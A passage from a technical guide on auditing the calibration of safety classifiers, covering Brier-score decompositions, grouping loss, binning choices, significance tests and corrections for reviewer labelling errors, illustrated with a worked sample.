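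Foster and Hart, in *Calibeating*, conclude that nobody should judge forecasters by their calibration score, because a forecaster can always make it arbitrarily small. They would use the Brier score instead and treat the uncertainty left after removing miscalibration as the measure of expertise. Their advice suits comparisons between forecasters, but an operator who relies on the probabilities to set a blocking threshold still needs the miscalibration term.

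Choosing the classifier with the least miscalibration can mean choosing the worse one. In an example from Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, two classifiers each give scores of 0.25 or 0.75, and all four combinations are equally common. No items are violating when both scores are 0.25, all are when both scores are 0.75, and half are when the scores differ. Each classifier alone is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.1875.

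The average of the two scores is miscalibrated, by 0.031, because items with an average of 0.25 are never violating and those with an average of 0.75 always are. But its Brier score is better, at 0.156, because it separates violating from non-violating items much better. Remapping 0.25 to 0 and 0.75 to 1 lowers the Brier score further, to 0.125. A team that combines several safety monitors should therefore expect to recalibrate the combined score, even if it has already calibrated each monitor.

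A low total loss limits the miscalibration only loosely. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) derives upper limits on the Brier scores that fine-tuned guard models will have on new data, and presents them as guarantees of calibration as well as accuracy. Neither part of the two-part split can be negative, so a limit on the total also applies to the miscalibration. But even an auditor who knew that the Brier score in the worked sample was exactly 0.0793 could conclude only that the miscalibration term was at most 0.0793, when it is actually 0.0051.

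### Grouping loss

Items with the same score can have different risks. Let q be the probability that an item is labelled violating, given everything in the classifier's input. At each score, r is the average of q.

By the Brier score, the remaining uncertainty at that score is r(1 − r), or r − r². If the classifier gave each item its own q instead, the remaining uncertainty would be the average of q(1 − q), which is r minus the average of q². The first amount exceeds the second by the average of q² minus r², which is the variance of q. So

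r(1 − r) = variance of q + average of q(1 − q)

The variance is the grouping loss, which measures information that is in the input but missing from the score. No classifier that receives the same input can reduce the other part. With cross-entropy, the grouping loss is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between q and r, which equals the information the input adds about the label once the score is known.

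Suppose 30 of the 60 items scored 0.60 are requests for fiction, and 3 of these are violating, compared with 21 of the other 30. The two rates, 10% and 70%, are each 30 percentage points from the overall 40%, so the grouping loss at this score is 0.30² = 0.09, which leaves 0.15 of the 0.24. Averaged over all 1,000 items, missing this one distinction adds 0.0054 to the loss, slightly more than all of the classifier's miscalibration does. Remapping 0.60 to 0.40 would make the score correct on average, but it would still be four times the actual rate for fiction and far below the rate for the rest.

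*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which a language model states a confidence of 0.90 in every answer, 80% of its answers are right, and every error comes from confusing minutes with hours. Lowering the confidence to 0.80 brings the calibration error to zero but reduces the squared loss only from 0.17 to 0.16. A program that could recognise the questions on which the model makes this error could remove the remaining 0.16.

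The share of the remaining uncertainty that is grouping loss depends on what the labels represent. If every reviewer would flag the same 24 of the 60 items, q is 1 for those and 0 for the others, and the whole 0.24 is grouping loss. If 40% of reviewers would flag each item, there is no grouping loss and no classifier could do better. Lamb and colleagues assume that each prompt and response has one correct verdict, determined by the text. On that assumption, all remaining uncertainty is grouping loss for a classifier that takes both as input, and a better classifier could in principle eliminate it.

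Papers differ on whether "calibration loss" includes grouping loss. *Calibrating sufficiently* (Tasche, 2021) includes it, because a score that differs from q is wrong for that item. Berta and colleagues count it as part of refinement, the remaining uncertainty. The 60 items in the fiction example have a calibration loss of 0.13 by Tasche's definition and 0.04 by Berta and colleagues' definition. Tasche also shows that grouping loss disappears if the score always rises with q, so a classifier that ranked every item exactly by its true risk would lose no information.

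### Estimating grouping loss

Nobody observes q directly, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound for the grouping loss. They bin items with similar scores, then split each bin into regions with a decision tree, which sorts items through a series of yes-or-no conditions. These conditions use the activations in the network's next-to-last layer and are chosen to separate the labels as well as possible. They build the tree on one part of the data and measure each region's rate on another, so that overfitting doesn't inflate the estimate.

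The tree's estimate of the grouping loss is the variance of the regions' rates around the bin's overall rate. In the fiction example, two regions with rates of 10% and 70% would give 0.09. Items within a region may still differ, so the estimate is a lower bound.

The raw estimate needs two corrections. The first is for chance differences in rates between small regions. If all 60 items had a 40% risk and the tree split them into twelve regions of five, chance alone would produce an apparent grouping loss of about 0.044. The method subtracts an estimate of this effect, and Perez-Lebel and colleagues suggest about a dozen items per region. The second correction is for score differences within a bin, which also make rates differ. They fit a smooth calibration curve and subtract its variance within each bin.

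They tested 15 image classifiers on pictures unlike their training photographs, such as paintings, toys and tattoos. Most classifiers had substantial grouping loss, and recalibration did not reduce it. One recalibrated model looked well calibrated overall but was strongly overconfident on one set of images and underconfident on another. They found little or no grouping loss on ordinary photographs. A language model that sorted questions by topic showed the same pattern, with grouping loss on five topics it had not been trained on but no sign of it on five topics from its training.

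Although these were not safety classifiers, the pattern suggests that auditors should look for grouping loss where traffic differs from the training data, such as in a newly supported language or a new style of jailbreak. A typical audit has too few labels for a detailed tree, but with the 60 items scored 0.60, an auditor could test one or two divisions chosen in advance, such as fiction against everything else. A large difference would be good evidence of grouping loss. Finding none would not rule it out, because the important difference might lie along a division the auditor didn't test.

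### What can reduce each part

The classifier's input may also omit things the reviewers saw. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado cover such cases with a chain rule that works for any proper loss. It uses levels of information that each include the one before, such as the score, the classifier's input and everything the reviewers saw. The best possible prediction at each level is the true violation rate given that information. The total loss is the miscalibration of the score, plus the average divergence between the best predictions at each pair of neighbouring levels, plus the entropy left at the last level. The proof applies the two-part split once per level.

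Suppose the classifier reads only a user's last message, while the reviewers read the whole conversation. Of the 30 items scored 0.60 that are not fiction, 15 follow earlier messages that reveal a harmful purpose, and every reviewer would flag them. The other 15 are ambiguous, and 40% of reviewers would flag each one. The earlier messages make no difference for the fiction items, and 10% of reviewers would flag each one. The average Brier loss of 0.28 at this score then has four parts.

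| Part | Brier loss at a score of 0.60 | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | 0.040 | Remapping the score |
| Grouping loss | 0.090 | Retraining or replacing the classifier |
| Missing context | 0.045 | Giving the classifier the whole conversation |
| Reviewer disagreement | 0.105 | Clarifying the policy |

Remapping is the easiest remedy, but here it reduces only the smallest part of the loss. It also may not remove all the miscalibration, since most teams want a correction that keeps the order of the scores. Suppose that 40% of the 100 items scored 0.30 were violating, but only 20% of the 60 items scored 0.60 were. An order-preserving correction cannot score the second group below the first, so the best it can do is give all 160 items a score of 0.325. Dey and colleagues call the resulting loss the pooling gap, and in this example it adds 0.0015 to the Brier score of the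 whole sample. In the actual worked sample, the gap is zero.

Recalibrating on limited data can raise the loss. On a dataset of German credit applicants, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado found that recalibration lowered the cross-entropy of a logistic regression from 0.73 to 0.55 but raised the cross-entropy of a random forest (a classifier made of many decision trees) from 0.52 to 0.63.

Retraining can reduce the grouping loss if the classifier learns a distinction it did not make before. Berta and colleagues found that miscalibration and remaining uncertainty usually reach their lowest points at different times during training, so the version with the lowest total loss is a compromise between the two. They argue that it is better to keep the version with the lowest remaining uncertainty and recalibrate it afterwards.

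The same reasoning applies to choosing between finished classifiers. A perfectly calibrated classifier with a Brier score of 0.0770 would beat the one in the worked sample before recalibration but lose to it afterwards, because remapping lowers the sample classifier's score to 0.0743. The split would also help interpret *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which found that the guard models WildGuard and Qwen3Guard classify harmful content well but do worse on the Brier score and cross-entropy. The weaker results may be mostly due to miscalibration, in which case a team could keep the models and recalibrate their probabilities.

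Retraining a classifier on last messages alone can't tell it what the user said earlier, so the only remedy is to include the missing context in its input. An auditor can estimate the benefit by having one group of reviewers label some items with the context and a different group label the same items seeing only what the classifier sees. If reviewers disagree with each other much more often without the context, the classifier probably needs it too.

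Clarifying the policy reduces disagreement caused by vague wording, but it settles disagreement about values only if someone decides whose view counts. Reviewers' mistakes also increase the measured uncertainty, and they can make a well-calibrated classifier look miscalibrated. Labelling each item by the majority vote of a larger panel would usually lower the measured uncertainty, but it would change what the score is supposed to predict without improving the classifier.

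## Telling real miscalibration from chance

Even a perfectly calibrated classifier's probabilities rarely match a sample of labels exactly. If 60 items each have a 60% chance of violating the policy, reviewers will usually flag between 29 and 43 of them, and exactly 36 only about a tenth of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier miscalibration term count gaps in either direction as error, so chance pushes both above zero. In the worked sample, ECE is 0.036 and the miscalibration term is 0.0051. An auditor needs to compare these figures with what a perfectly calibrated classifier would get if it gave the same probabilities.

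### Redrawing the labels

The auditor can find out by simulation. Keep the 1,000 scores, throw away the human labels and give each item a random new label, which is 1 with probability s. The scores are now perfectly calibrated by construction, so any ECE that remains is due to chance. Repeating this several thousand times gives the null distribution, the range of values to expect from a perfect classifier. (If the auditor sampled by score, each repetition needs the same weights as the real audit.)

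| Risk probability | Expected violations | Found | Standard deviation by chance | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 12 | 18 | 3.4 | +1.7 |
| 0.10 | 20 | 20 | 4.2 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 30 | 20 | 4.6 | −2.2 |
| 0.60 | 36 | 24 | 3.8 | −3.2 |
| 0.90 | 36 | 28 | 1.9 | −4.2 |

For these scores, chance alone gives an average ECE of about 0.014, and an ECE above 0.023 only 5% of the time. Fewer than one redraw in a thousand would reach the observed 0.036, so the classifier is miscalibrated.

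Calculating the Brier term's average under perfect calibration doesn't require simulation. In a group of k items with score s, the expected squared gap is s(1 − s)/k. The group makes up k/n of the sample, so it adds s(1 − s)/n to the term, regardless of its size. The five groups together add 0.00065, about an eighth of the observed 0.0051. For cross-entropy, each group adds roughly 1/(2n), for a total of 0.0025, about a sixth of the observed 0.0149.

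The noise therefore grows with the number of groups. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) puts the total bias of the squared error at about B/n for B groups and n labeled examples. With the same number of labels, a classifier with 50 different scores would have about ten times as much bias as one with five.

Subtracting 0.014 from 0.036 does not give the real miscalibration, because chance inflates the measured error less when a classifier really is miscalibrated. If a classifier overstates a group's risk by 20 points, chance sometimes makes the measured gap larger and sometimes smaller, which mostly averages out. If the true gap is zero, chance can only make the measured gap larger. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) confirmed this in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, using simulated classifiers whose true error they knew. They found that measured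 error was inflated most for perfectly calibrated classifiers.

### Correcting for the noise

For the Brier term, there is a simple correction. Ferro and Fricker, and separately Bröcker, proposed subtracting an estimate of the noise from each group's squared gap. With r as the observed rate, the corrected value for a group of k items is

(s − r)² − r(1 − r)/(k − 1)

Averaged over the worked sample, the correction lowers the miscalibration term from 0.0051 to 0.0043. It subtracts 0.00074 instead of 0.00065 because it uses the observed rates rather than assuming that the scores are right.

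Chance also inflates the resolution, because it makes the observed rates vary more than the true rates. Correcting for this lowers the resolution from 0.0236 to 0.0230, so the Brier score after a perfect remapping would be about 0.0750, not 0.0743. Bröcker's *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (2011) makes the general point that the uncorrected split overstates what recalibration can achieve.

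The correction can change the conclusion when miscalibration is small. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013) examined ten years of daily forecasts of whether the temperature in Dresden would be more than 5 degrees above the seasonal norm. The miscalibration term was 0.00091 before correction and 0.00041 after it, with a standard error of about 0.00045, so the forecasts may have had no miscalibration. A corrected term can also be negative, which is not evidence of miscalibration.

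ECE is harder to correct because it uses absolute gaps. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, show that an unbiased estimate is impossible even in the simplest setting, and aim for one that is too low on average instead of too high. They fit a remapping on four fifths of the data and use the remapping only to guess, for each item in the remaining fifth, whether the true rate is above or below the score s. If the guess is "above", an item with label y contributes y − s, and if it is "below", s − y. They repeat this with each fifth held out in turn and average the results. A wrong guess makes the contribution negative on average, so poor guesses can only lower the expected result.

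One study tested 17 estimators on 176 classifiers, using simulated labels so that the true error was known. Most methods that fitted and measured on the same items overestimated ECE in 69 to 98% of trials. The versions that used separate items for fitting and measuring did so in 13 to 34%. The new method recovered a median of 84% of the true absolute error but only 37% of the true squared error, so it isn't a good replacement for the corrected Brier term when there are only a few distinct scores.

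### How bins change the answer

The worked sample has only five distinct scores, so each score can be its own group. With most classifiers, the auditor has to choose bins. Narrow bins hold few items, which adds noise. Wide bins can hide errors, because an overstatement and an understatement in the same bin cancel. With only two bins, split at 0.50, the ECE of the worked sample falls from 0.036 to 0.024. The whole drop comes from the lower bin, where items scored 0.02 had 6 more violations than predicted and items scored 0.30 had 10 fewer, leaving a net error of only 4.

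Kumar and colleagues prove that binning never increases the true calibration error and can hide nearly all of it. Suppose half the items score 0.499 and none of them are violating, while the other half score 0.501 and all of them are. A single bin containing both halves has a mean score of 0.50 and a violation rate of 50%, so its measured error is zero, although each score is wrong by about 50 percentage points. When they tested an image classifier on 25,000 pictures, 15 bins gave a calibration error of about 0.02, and finer bins gave at least twice that.

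The bins can have equal width, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, or hold equal numbers of items. Roelofs and colleagues recommend equal counts, which gave less bias in their simulations. They start with two bins and add more until the observed rates no longer rise steadily with the score. They used this binning to choose the best of three recalibration methods for each of ten image classifiers. The choice matched that of a more careful estimate for seven classifiers, compared with three for the usual ECE, which has 15 bins of equal width.

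Bins with equal counts can group a safety classifier's high scores together, because most of its scores are low. Five such bins in the worked sample would put the items scored 0.30, 0.60 and 0.90 in one bin, with a mean score of 0.51 and an observed rate of 36%. The auditor would see a 15-point overstatement but not that it is 10 points at one score and 20 at the other two. A better plan is to sample more high-scoring items and place some bin edges at the thresholds operators use.

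The auditor should choose the bins before seeing the labels. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted the same 86 rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins and got three very different diagrams. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, warn that the freedom to choose bins lets analysts fudge their results, which matters more if a regulator relies on them.

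### Measures without bins

Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan use isotonic regression to choose the bins from the data. The method sorts items by score and merges neighbouring groups whenever the lower-scoring one has the higher observed rate, until the rates no longer fall as the score rises. The resulting groups are the bins. In the worked sample the rates already rise, so nothing merges and ECE stays at 0.036. The method assumes that the true rate never falls as the score rises. This is usually reasonable, but it can fail if, for example, a classifier gives very high scores to harmless news reports about weapons. Isotonic regression also fits the noise in the labels, so its results still need to be compared with a null distribution.

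*Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) introduces a measure of the same name that replaces bins with a moving average. At each point on the scale, smooth ECE averages the differences y − s of nearby items, giving closer ones more weight, and then adds up the absolute values of these averages. The method sets the width of the neighbourhood equal to the resulting error, so the auditor has no settings to choose. In the worked sample, smooth ECE is also about 0.036, because scores with opposite errors are too far apart to cancel.

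Errors at scores closer together than this width do cancel, as they would for the items at 0.499 and 0.501. Błasiok and Nakkiran intend this, because smooth ECE measures roughly how far scores would have to move to become calibrated, and moving each of these scores by 0.001, to 0.50, would make that classifier perfectly calibrated. This definition of error suits an operator who treats 0.499 and 0.501 alike.

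Like ordinary ECE, smooth ECE can be low even when the score is constant. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, reduced an image classifier's smooth ECE to 0.002 by giving every prediction the same confidence.

Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues prefer a running total. They sort the items by score and add up each label minus its score. In the worked sample, the total after each group is +6, +6, −4, −16 and −24 violations. On a graph, the line rises where the classifier understates the risk and falls where it overstates it. The distance between the highest and lowest points is 30 violations, or 0.030 of the sample, which is the largest total error over any continuous range of scores. Here that range is the 200 items scored 0.30 or more, whose scores add up to 102 expected violations, while reviewers found 72.

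For a perfectly calibrated classifier, the expected distance is about 1.6 times the standard deviation of the final total. Here the standard deviation is 8.3, so chance alone would give a distance of about 13 violations, compared with the observed 30. This calculation assumes independent labels and many distinct scores. With only five distinct scores, redrawing the labels is safer. Running totals are good at finding errors that persist over a range of scores but poor at finding errors that alternate between neighbouring scores.

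### Why tests disagree

Significance tests measure how surprising the labels would be if every score were correct. Here are five applied to the worked sample, with approximate probabilities.

| Test | Result | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Total count | z = −2.9 | 0.004 |
| Spiegelhalter's test | z = 2.0 | 0.05 |
| Range of the running total | 3.6 standard deviations | 0.001 |
| Chi-square over five groups | 35.6 on 5 degrees of freedom | 1 in a million |
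| Logistic intercept and slope | 29.7 on 2 degrees of freedom | 4 in 10 million |

The total-count test compares the 110 violations found with the 134 expected. The difference of −24, divided by 8.3, gives −2.9. The test adds the groups' gaps with equal weight, so the understatement at 0.02 cancels part of the overstatement elsewhere. This test is enough for an operator who uses the scores only to estimate the number of violations.

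Spiegelhalter's test, from 1986, asks whether the Brier score is what the classifier's own probabilities imply. If they were right, the expected score would be the average of s(1 − s), or 0.0688. The actual score is 0.0793. For a single item, the difference between the actual and expected loss is

(s − y)² − s(1 − s) = (y − s)(1 − 2s)

so the test weights each gap by 1 − 2s. From the lowest score to the highest, the groups contribute +5.8, 0, −4.0, +2.4 and +6.4, which add up to 10.6. The standard deviation by chance is 5.3, hence z = 2.0.

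*Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers* (2026) calls Spiegelhalter's test one of the most widely used formal calibration tests. But the 20-point gap at 0.60 barely counts here because its weight is only −0.2. The overstatement at 0.30 lowers the result, because items scored 0.30 produce smaller losses than expected when fewer of them are violating. A gap at exactly 0.50 has no weight, so 200 items with that score wouldn't affect z even if none of them were violating. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) suggests changing the weights to suit the decisions that matter. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) ranks 21 classifiers by calibration using the size of Spiegelhalter's z, which is risky because large errors can cancel and leave a small z.

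The chi-square test squares the values in the last column of the first table and adds them up, so positive and negative values can't cancel. Half of the total comes from the 40 items scored 0.90. The test has 5 degrees of freedom because nobody fitted the classifier to these labels. The probability in the table relies on a normal approximation, which is poor for the 0.90 group because only 4 harmless items are expected. The approximation puts the chance of finding 12 or more harmless items at about 1 in 80,000, while the exact figure is about 1 in 2,600. The conclusion is the same either way, but with small groups the auditor should get the probability by redrawing labels.

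The last test fits a line to the log-odds:

ln(r / (1 − r)) = α + β ln(s / (1 − s))

A calibrated classifier has an intercept α of 0 and a slope β of 1. The best fit here is α = −0.71 and β = 0.71, with standard errors of 0.14 and 0.06. A slope below 1 means that the scores are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means that they are too close to 0.50. The intercept gives the correction at a score of 0.50, where the true rate is about 33%. To check whether the scores are too high or too low overall, the auditor can fix the slope at 1 and fit only the intercept. This gives −0.38, so the stated odds are about 1.5 times too high.

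The fitted line predicts rates of 3.1%, 9.4%, 21.2%, 39.5% and 69.8%, very close to the observed ones, so its slope and intercept describe all the miscalibration detectable in this sample. The test is powerful because it is designed for just the kind of miscalibration that a line can describe. It can miss a curved pattern, such as overstated risk at both ends of the scale and understated risk in the middle.

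An auditor should choose the main test before running any of the five, to avoid reporting whichever result is most convenient. Testing the intercept and slope is a good default, and the chi-square test can then check for other patterns of miscalibration.

### Intervals for one score

Operators often want to check a single score. Of the 40 items scored 0.90, 28 (70%) were violating. The usual normal approximation, 0.70 ± 1.96 √(0.70 × 0.30 / 40), gives a 95% interval of roughly 56% to 84%. The Clopper-Pearson method avoids this approximation. Its lower limit is the true violation rate at which 28 or more violations would have a 2.5% chance, and its upper limit is the rate at which 28 or fewer would. This gives about 53% to 83%, so both intervals exclude the predicted 90%.

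With five separate 95% intervals, there is a 23% chance that at least one excludes the true rate. *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions* (Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues, 2022) combines Clopper-Pearson limits into a band that covers the whole calibration curve with 95% confidence, assuming only that the true rate never falls as the score rises. The band is narrowest near 0 and 1, which suits safety scores, but it needs at least 5,000 labels to be useful.

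The bootstrap is a more flexible way to get an interval. The auditor draws 1,000 items from the sample with replacement, recalculates the measure and repeats this many times. The bootstrap works well for gaps at single scores and for the intercept and slope. For ECE and the Brier miscalibration term, resampling adds noise to the sampling noise already in the measure. In the worked sample, the bootstrap values of the Brier term would average 0.0058, above both the observed 0.0051 and the corrected 0.0043. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) instead builds an interval around the corrected estimate.

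### Items that belong together

All these calculations assume independent items. Safety data often violate this assumption, because one conversation can supply many prompts, and a classifier that misreads the first will probably misread the rest. If each conversation supplies m items and the errors within it have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the total count grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

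If the worked sample came from 200 conversations of five items each, with a correlation of 0.30 between items in the same conversation, the variance of the total count would be 2.2 times as large. Its z-value would shrink from −2.9 to about −2.0, which is borderline significant.

The auditor can account for related items by bootstrapping whole conversations, which means drawing conversations with replacement, keeping all the items in each one and recalculating the gaps. If some users have many conversations, the auditor should draw users instead. Redrawing each label independently treats related items as unrelated, which makes the null distribution too narrow.

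### Gaps that matter

With enough labels, even a slightly miscalibrated classifier will fail a significance test. If a million items scored 0.10 had a violation rate of 10.2%, the gap would be more than six standard errors, but few operators would care. In a real example from Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues, the standard chi-square test clearly rejected the calibration of a model that predicts low birth weight, although their confidence band contained the diagonal, which represents perfect calibration, at every probability.

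One suggested approach is to choose the largest acceptable gap in advance and accept the classifier only if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within that limit. This prevents a classifier from passing just because the audit was too small to detect a problem. In the worked sample, the observed rate for the 200 items scored 0.10 is exactly 10%, but its 95% interval runs from about 6% to 15%. Showing that the gap is below 3 points would take nearly 400 such items, even if the observed rate were again exactly 10%.

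How large a gap is acceptable depends on the decision. An operator who blocks items above 0.50 would still block those scored 0.90 if their actual risk were 70%. The gap at 0.60 is statistically weaker, but it matters more to this operator because correcting it would reverse the decision to block.

The gap at 0.02 may be the most important one in ordinary traffic, but if the true rate were 2%, 18 or more violations would still appear among these 600 items about 6% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting this gap would require about 1,750 reviews at that score, according to the earlier sample-size formula for rare violations.

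## Allowing for reviewers' mistakes

The tests so far treat every human label as correct, but reviewers flag some harmless items and miss some violating ones. These mistakes can make a well-calibrated classifier look miscalibrated. An auditor who knows roughly how often reviewers make each kind of mistake can correct for them if every item has one right answer, called the reference label. The correction doesn't help with unclear items on which careful reviewers would still disagree.

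### How mistakes change the observed rate

Let a be the reviewers' false-positive rate, the chance that they flag a harmless item, and let b be their detection rate, the chance that they flag a violating one. If a share m of the items with a given score are truly violating, the share that reviewers flag is

r = b m + a(1 − m) = a + (b − a)m

Suppose a is 2% and b is 85%. If the classifier is perfectly calibrated, m equals s and the observed rate is 0.02 + 0.83s. Reviewers then flag 76.7% of the items scored 0.90 and 3.7% of those scored 0.02. The two kinds of mistake cancel at a score of a / (1 − b + a), or about 0.12. The classifier seems to overstate the risk above that score and understate it below. An overconfident classifier produces the same pattern, as in the worked sample.

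Labeling more items the same way doesn't remove the error caused by reviewers' mistakes. A perfectly calibrated classifier with the worked sample's scores would still have a measured ECE of 0.024 from these mistakes alone, even with a million items. Taking a majority vote reduces the mistakes if reviewers err independently. A panel of three with these rates would flag only 0.1% of harmless items and catch 94% of violating ones.

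False positives matter most for rare harms. If 0.1% of items are violating, and reviewers catch 85% of those but wrongly flag 1% of the rest, they will report a rate of 1.08%, and 92% of their flags will be wrong. If they caught only 50%, the reported rate would still be 1.05%. Dobi and colleagues calculate that at a true rate of 0.1%, even a false-positive rate of 0.1% nearly doubles the estimate. Pinterest therefore treats a sudden rise in prevalence as suspect until experts have checked the flags that contributed most to it. An auditor of a rare harm can have an expert check every flag, which removes the false positives but doesn't find the violating items that reviewers missed.

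### Correcting the worked sample

Solving the formula for the true rate gives

m = (r − a) / (b − a)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to labels from language models. With a = 2% and b = 85%, the worked sample changes as follows.

| Risk probability | Observed rate | Corrected rate | Overstatement before | Overstatement after |
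|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3% | 1.2% | −1 point | 0.8 points |
| 0.10 | 10% | 9.6% | 0 | 0.4 points |
| 0.30 | 20% | 21.7% | 10 points | 8.3 points |
| 0.60 | 40% | 45.8% | 20 points | 14.2 points |
| 0.90 | 70% | 81.9% | 20 points | 8.1 points |

ECE falls from 0.036 to 0.026, and the Brier miscalibration term falls from 0.0051 to 0.0022. Part of that 0.0022 is due to chance. The previous section's correction for chance is now larger, about 0.0011, because dividing by b − a magnifies the noise. Subtracting it leaves about 0.0011.

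At a score of 0.02, correcting for reviewers' mistakes reverses the direction of the classifier's error. Reviewers flagged 18 of these 600 items, but with a false-positive rate of 2%, about 12 of those flags are probably mistakes. In the earlier example with another 9,000 such items, the estimated number of violations was 314 from the scores and 380 from the reviewers' labels. The corrected number is about 217, so the classifier would overestimate the total by 45%, rather than underestimate it as the comparison with the raw labels suggested.

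The evidence of miscalibration also becomes much weaker. The auditor now compares the share of items flagged at each score s with 0.02 + 0.83s, the share expected from these imperfect reviewers if the classifier is calibrated, instead of with s. The chi-square statistic drops from 35.6 to 7.5, and the probability of a value at least that large under perfect calibration rises from one in a million to 0.18. If the classifier were calibrated, these reviewers would be expected to flag about 131 items in total. They flagged 110, a difference with a probability of about 0.02. The sample therefore still suggests that the classifier overstates risk overall, but it no longer shows convincingly at which scores.

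The correction makes estimates less precise. Dividing by 0.83 increases the standard error of each rate by a fifth, so the auditor needs 45% more labels for the same precision. If reviewers caught only half of the violations, the auditor would need more than four times as many. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when a and b are close. The correction can also give impossible values, such as a negative rate whenever r is below a. An auditor can report a negative rate as zero but should keep the original value when averaging over groups, because replacing negative values with zero would raise the average.

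### Correcting the Brier score and cross-entropy

Mistaken labels also raise the remaining uncertainty. With the Brier score, the apparent uncertainty at one score is

r(1 − r) = (b − a)² m(1 − m) + m b(1 − b) + (1 − m) a(1 − a)

The first part is the real uncertainty, multiplied by 0.69 in this example. The other two parts come from reviewers' inconsistency and remain even if the classifier separates the items perfectly. On labels like those in the worked sample, a classifier that gave every violating item a 1 and every harmless item a 0 would have a Brier score of about 0.034 and an infinite cross-entropy.

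The auditor can correct the losses by replacing each label A with

U = (A − a) / (b − a)

A flag becomes 1.18 and a pass becomes −0.02. These values look odd, but U averages 1 over violating items and 0 over harmless ones, as correct labels would. The corrected losses are

Brier: s² + U(1 − 2s)

cross-entropy: −U ln s − (1 − U) ln(1 − s)

Both are unbiased if a and b are right. Putting U into the usual formula (s − U)² would be a mistake, because it equals the first formula only when the label is exactly 0 or 1. Individual corrected losses can be negative; for example, a flagged item scored 0.90 has a cross-entropy loss of −0.29.

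| Measure | Raw labels | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.0793 | 0.0646 |
| Brier: miscalibration | 0.0051 | 0.0022 |
| Brier: remaining uncertainty | 0.0743 | 0.0624 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.2756 | 0.2217 |
| Cross-entropy: miscalibration | 0.0149 | 0.0066 |
| Cross-entropy: remaining uncertainty | 0.2607 | 0.2151 |

Allowing for reviewers' mistakes raises the classifier's Brier skill from 19% to 33%. Most of the extra loss in the raw scores looked like an inability to tell items apart, so a team that relied on those scores might have replaced the classifier instead of getting better labels.

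### Measuring error rates with gold items

The most direct way to find a and b is to have reviewers label items whose reference labels experts have already settled. Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, use Pinterest's gold set of such items to measure how often labellers agree with each other and how often they match the experts. Labellers who agree with each other but not with the experts are probably misreading the policy in the same way.

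A gold set can still give the wrong a and b for an audit. Pinterest's gold set has a roughly even balance of violating and harmless items and deliberately includes unusual and difficult ones, so reviewers may do worse on it than on ordinary traffic. Dobi and colleagues therefore estimate the error rates from the part of the daily sample that people check, using the usual sampling weights. Auditors can do the same by sending a random subset of the audit items to experts, without showing them the first label.

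Published error rates for safety reviewers are scarce. Pinterest reports only the differences between language models and a single trained reviewer, but we can infer the reviewer's minimum error rates from them. For one policy, a model's false-positive rate was 2.7 percentage points lower than the reviewer's, so the reviewer must have wrongly flagged at least 2.7% of the harmless gold items. For another, a model's detection rate was 8.2 points higher, so the reviewer missed at least 8.2% of the violating gold items.

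In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reviewers checked an automated evaluator of jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to break its rules). The evaluator disagreed with the first human label on 84 responses. Reviewers who saw neither verdict relabelled those responses and changed 18 of the human labels. This shows how many mistakes reviewers can make in a single pass, but 18 out of 84 isn't their overall error rate because nobody rechecked the responses on which the evaluator and the first reviewer agreed.

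Agreement rates are easier to find than error rates. Two annotators in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) agreed on 89.6% of labels for harmful images. Their kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance, was 0.72. If each image has a right answer, at least one annotator was wrong on each of the other 10.4%, so their average error rate was at least 5.2%. It could have been much higher, because both may have been wrong on some of the labels they agreed on.

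Small gold sets give very uncertain corrections. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a study of image benchmarks, measured one annotator's errors on images whose correct labels were known. The annotator missed 29% of the wrong labels, so the observed share of wrong labels should be multiplied by about 1.4. But this estimate came from only 14 wrong labels, and its 95% interval corresponds to multipliers from about 1.1 to 2.4.

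### Estimating error rates without gold items

Repeated labels can be used to estimate a and b even if nobody knows the right answers. The usual method for three or more reviewers comes from Dawid and Skene (1979). It starts with rough guesses of the base rate and each reviewer's error rates, and uses them to calculate the probability that each item is violating, given who flagged it. It then treats these probabilities as fractional labels, re-estimates the error rates and base rate, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

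For example, suppose three reviewers each have a = 2% and b = 85%, and the base rate is 10.8%, the corrected figure for the worked sample. The probability that an item is violating is 97% if two of them flag it and 11% if only one does. A reviewer who often flags items that the other two pass will therefore get a high estimated false-positive rate.

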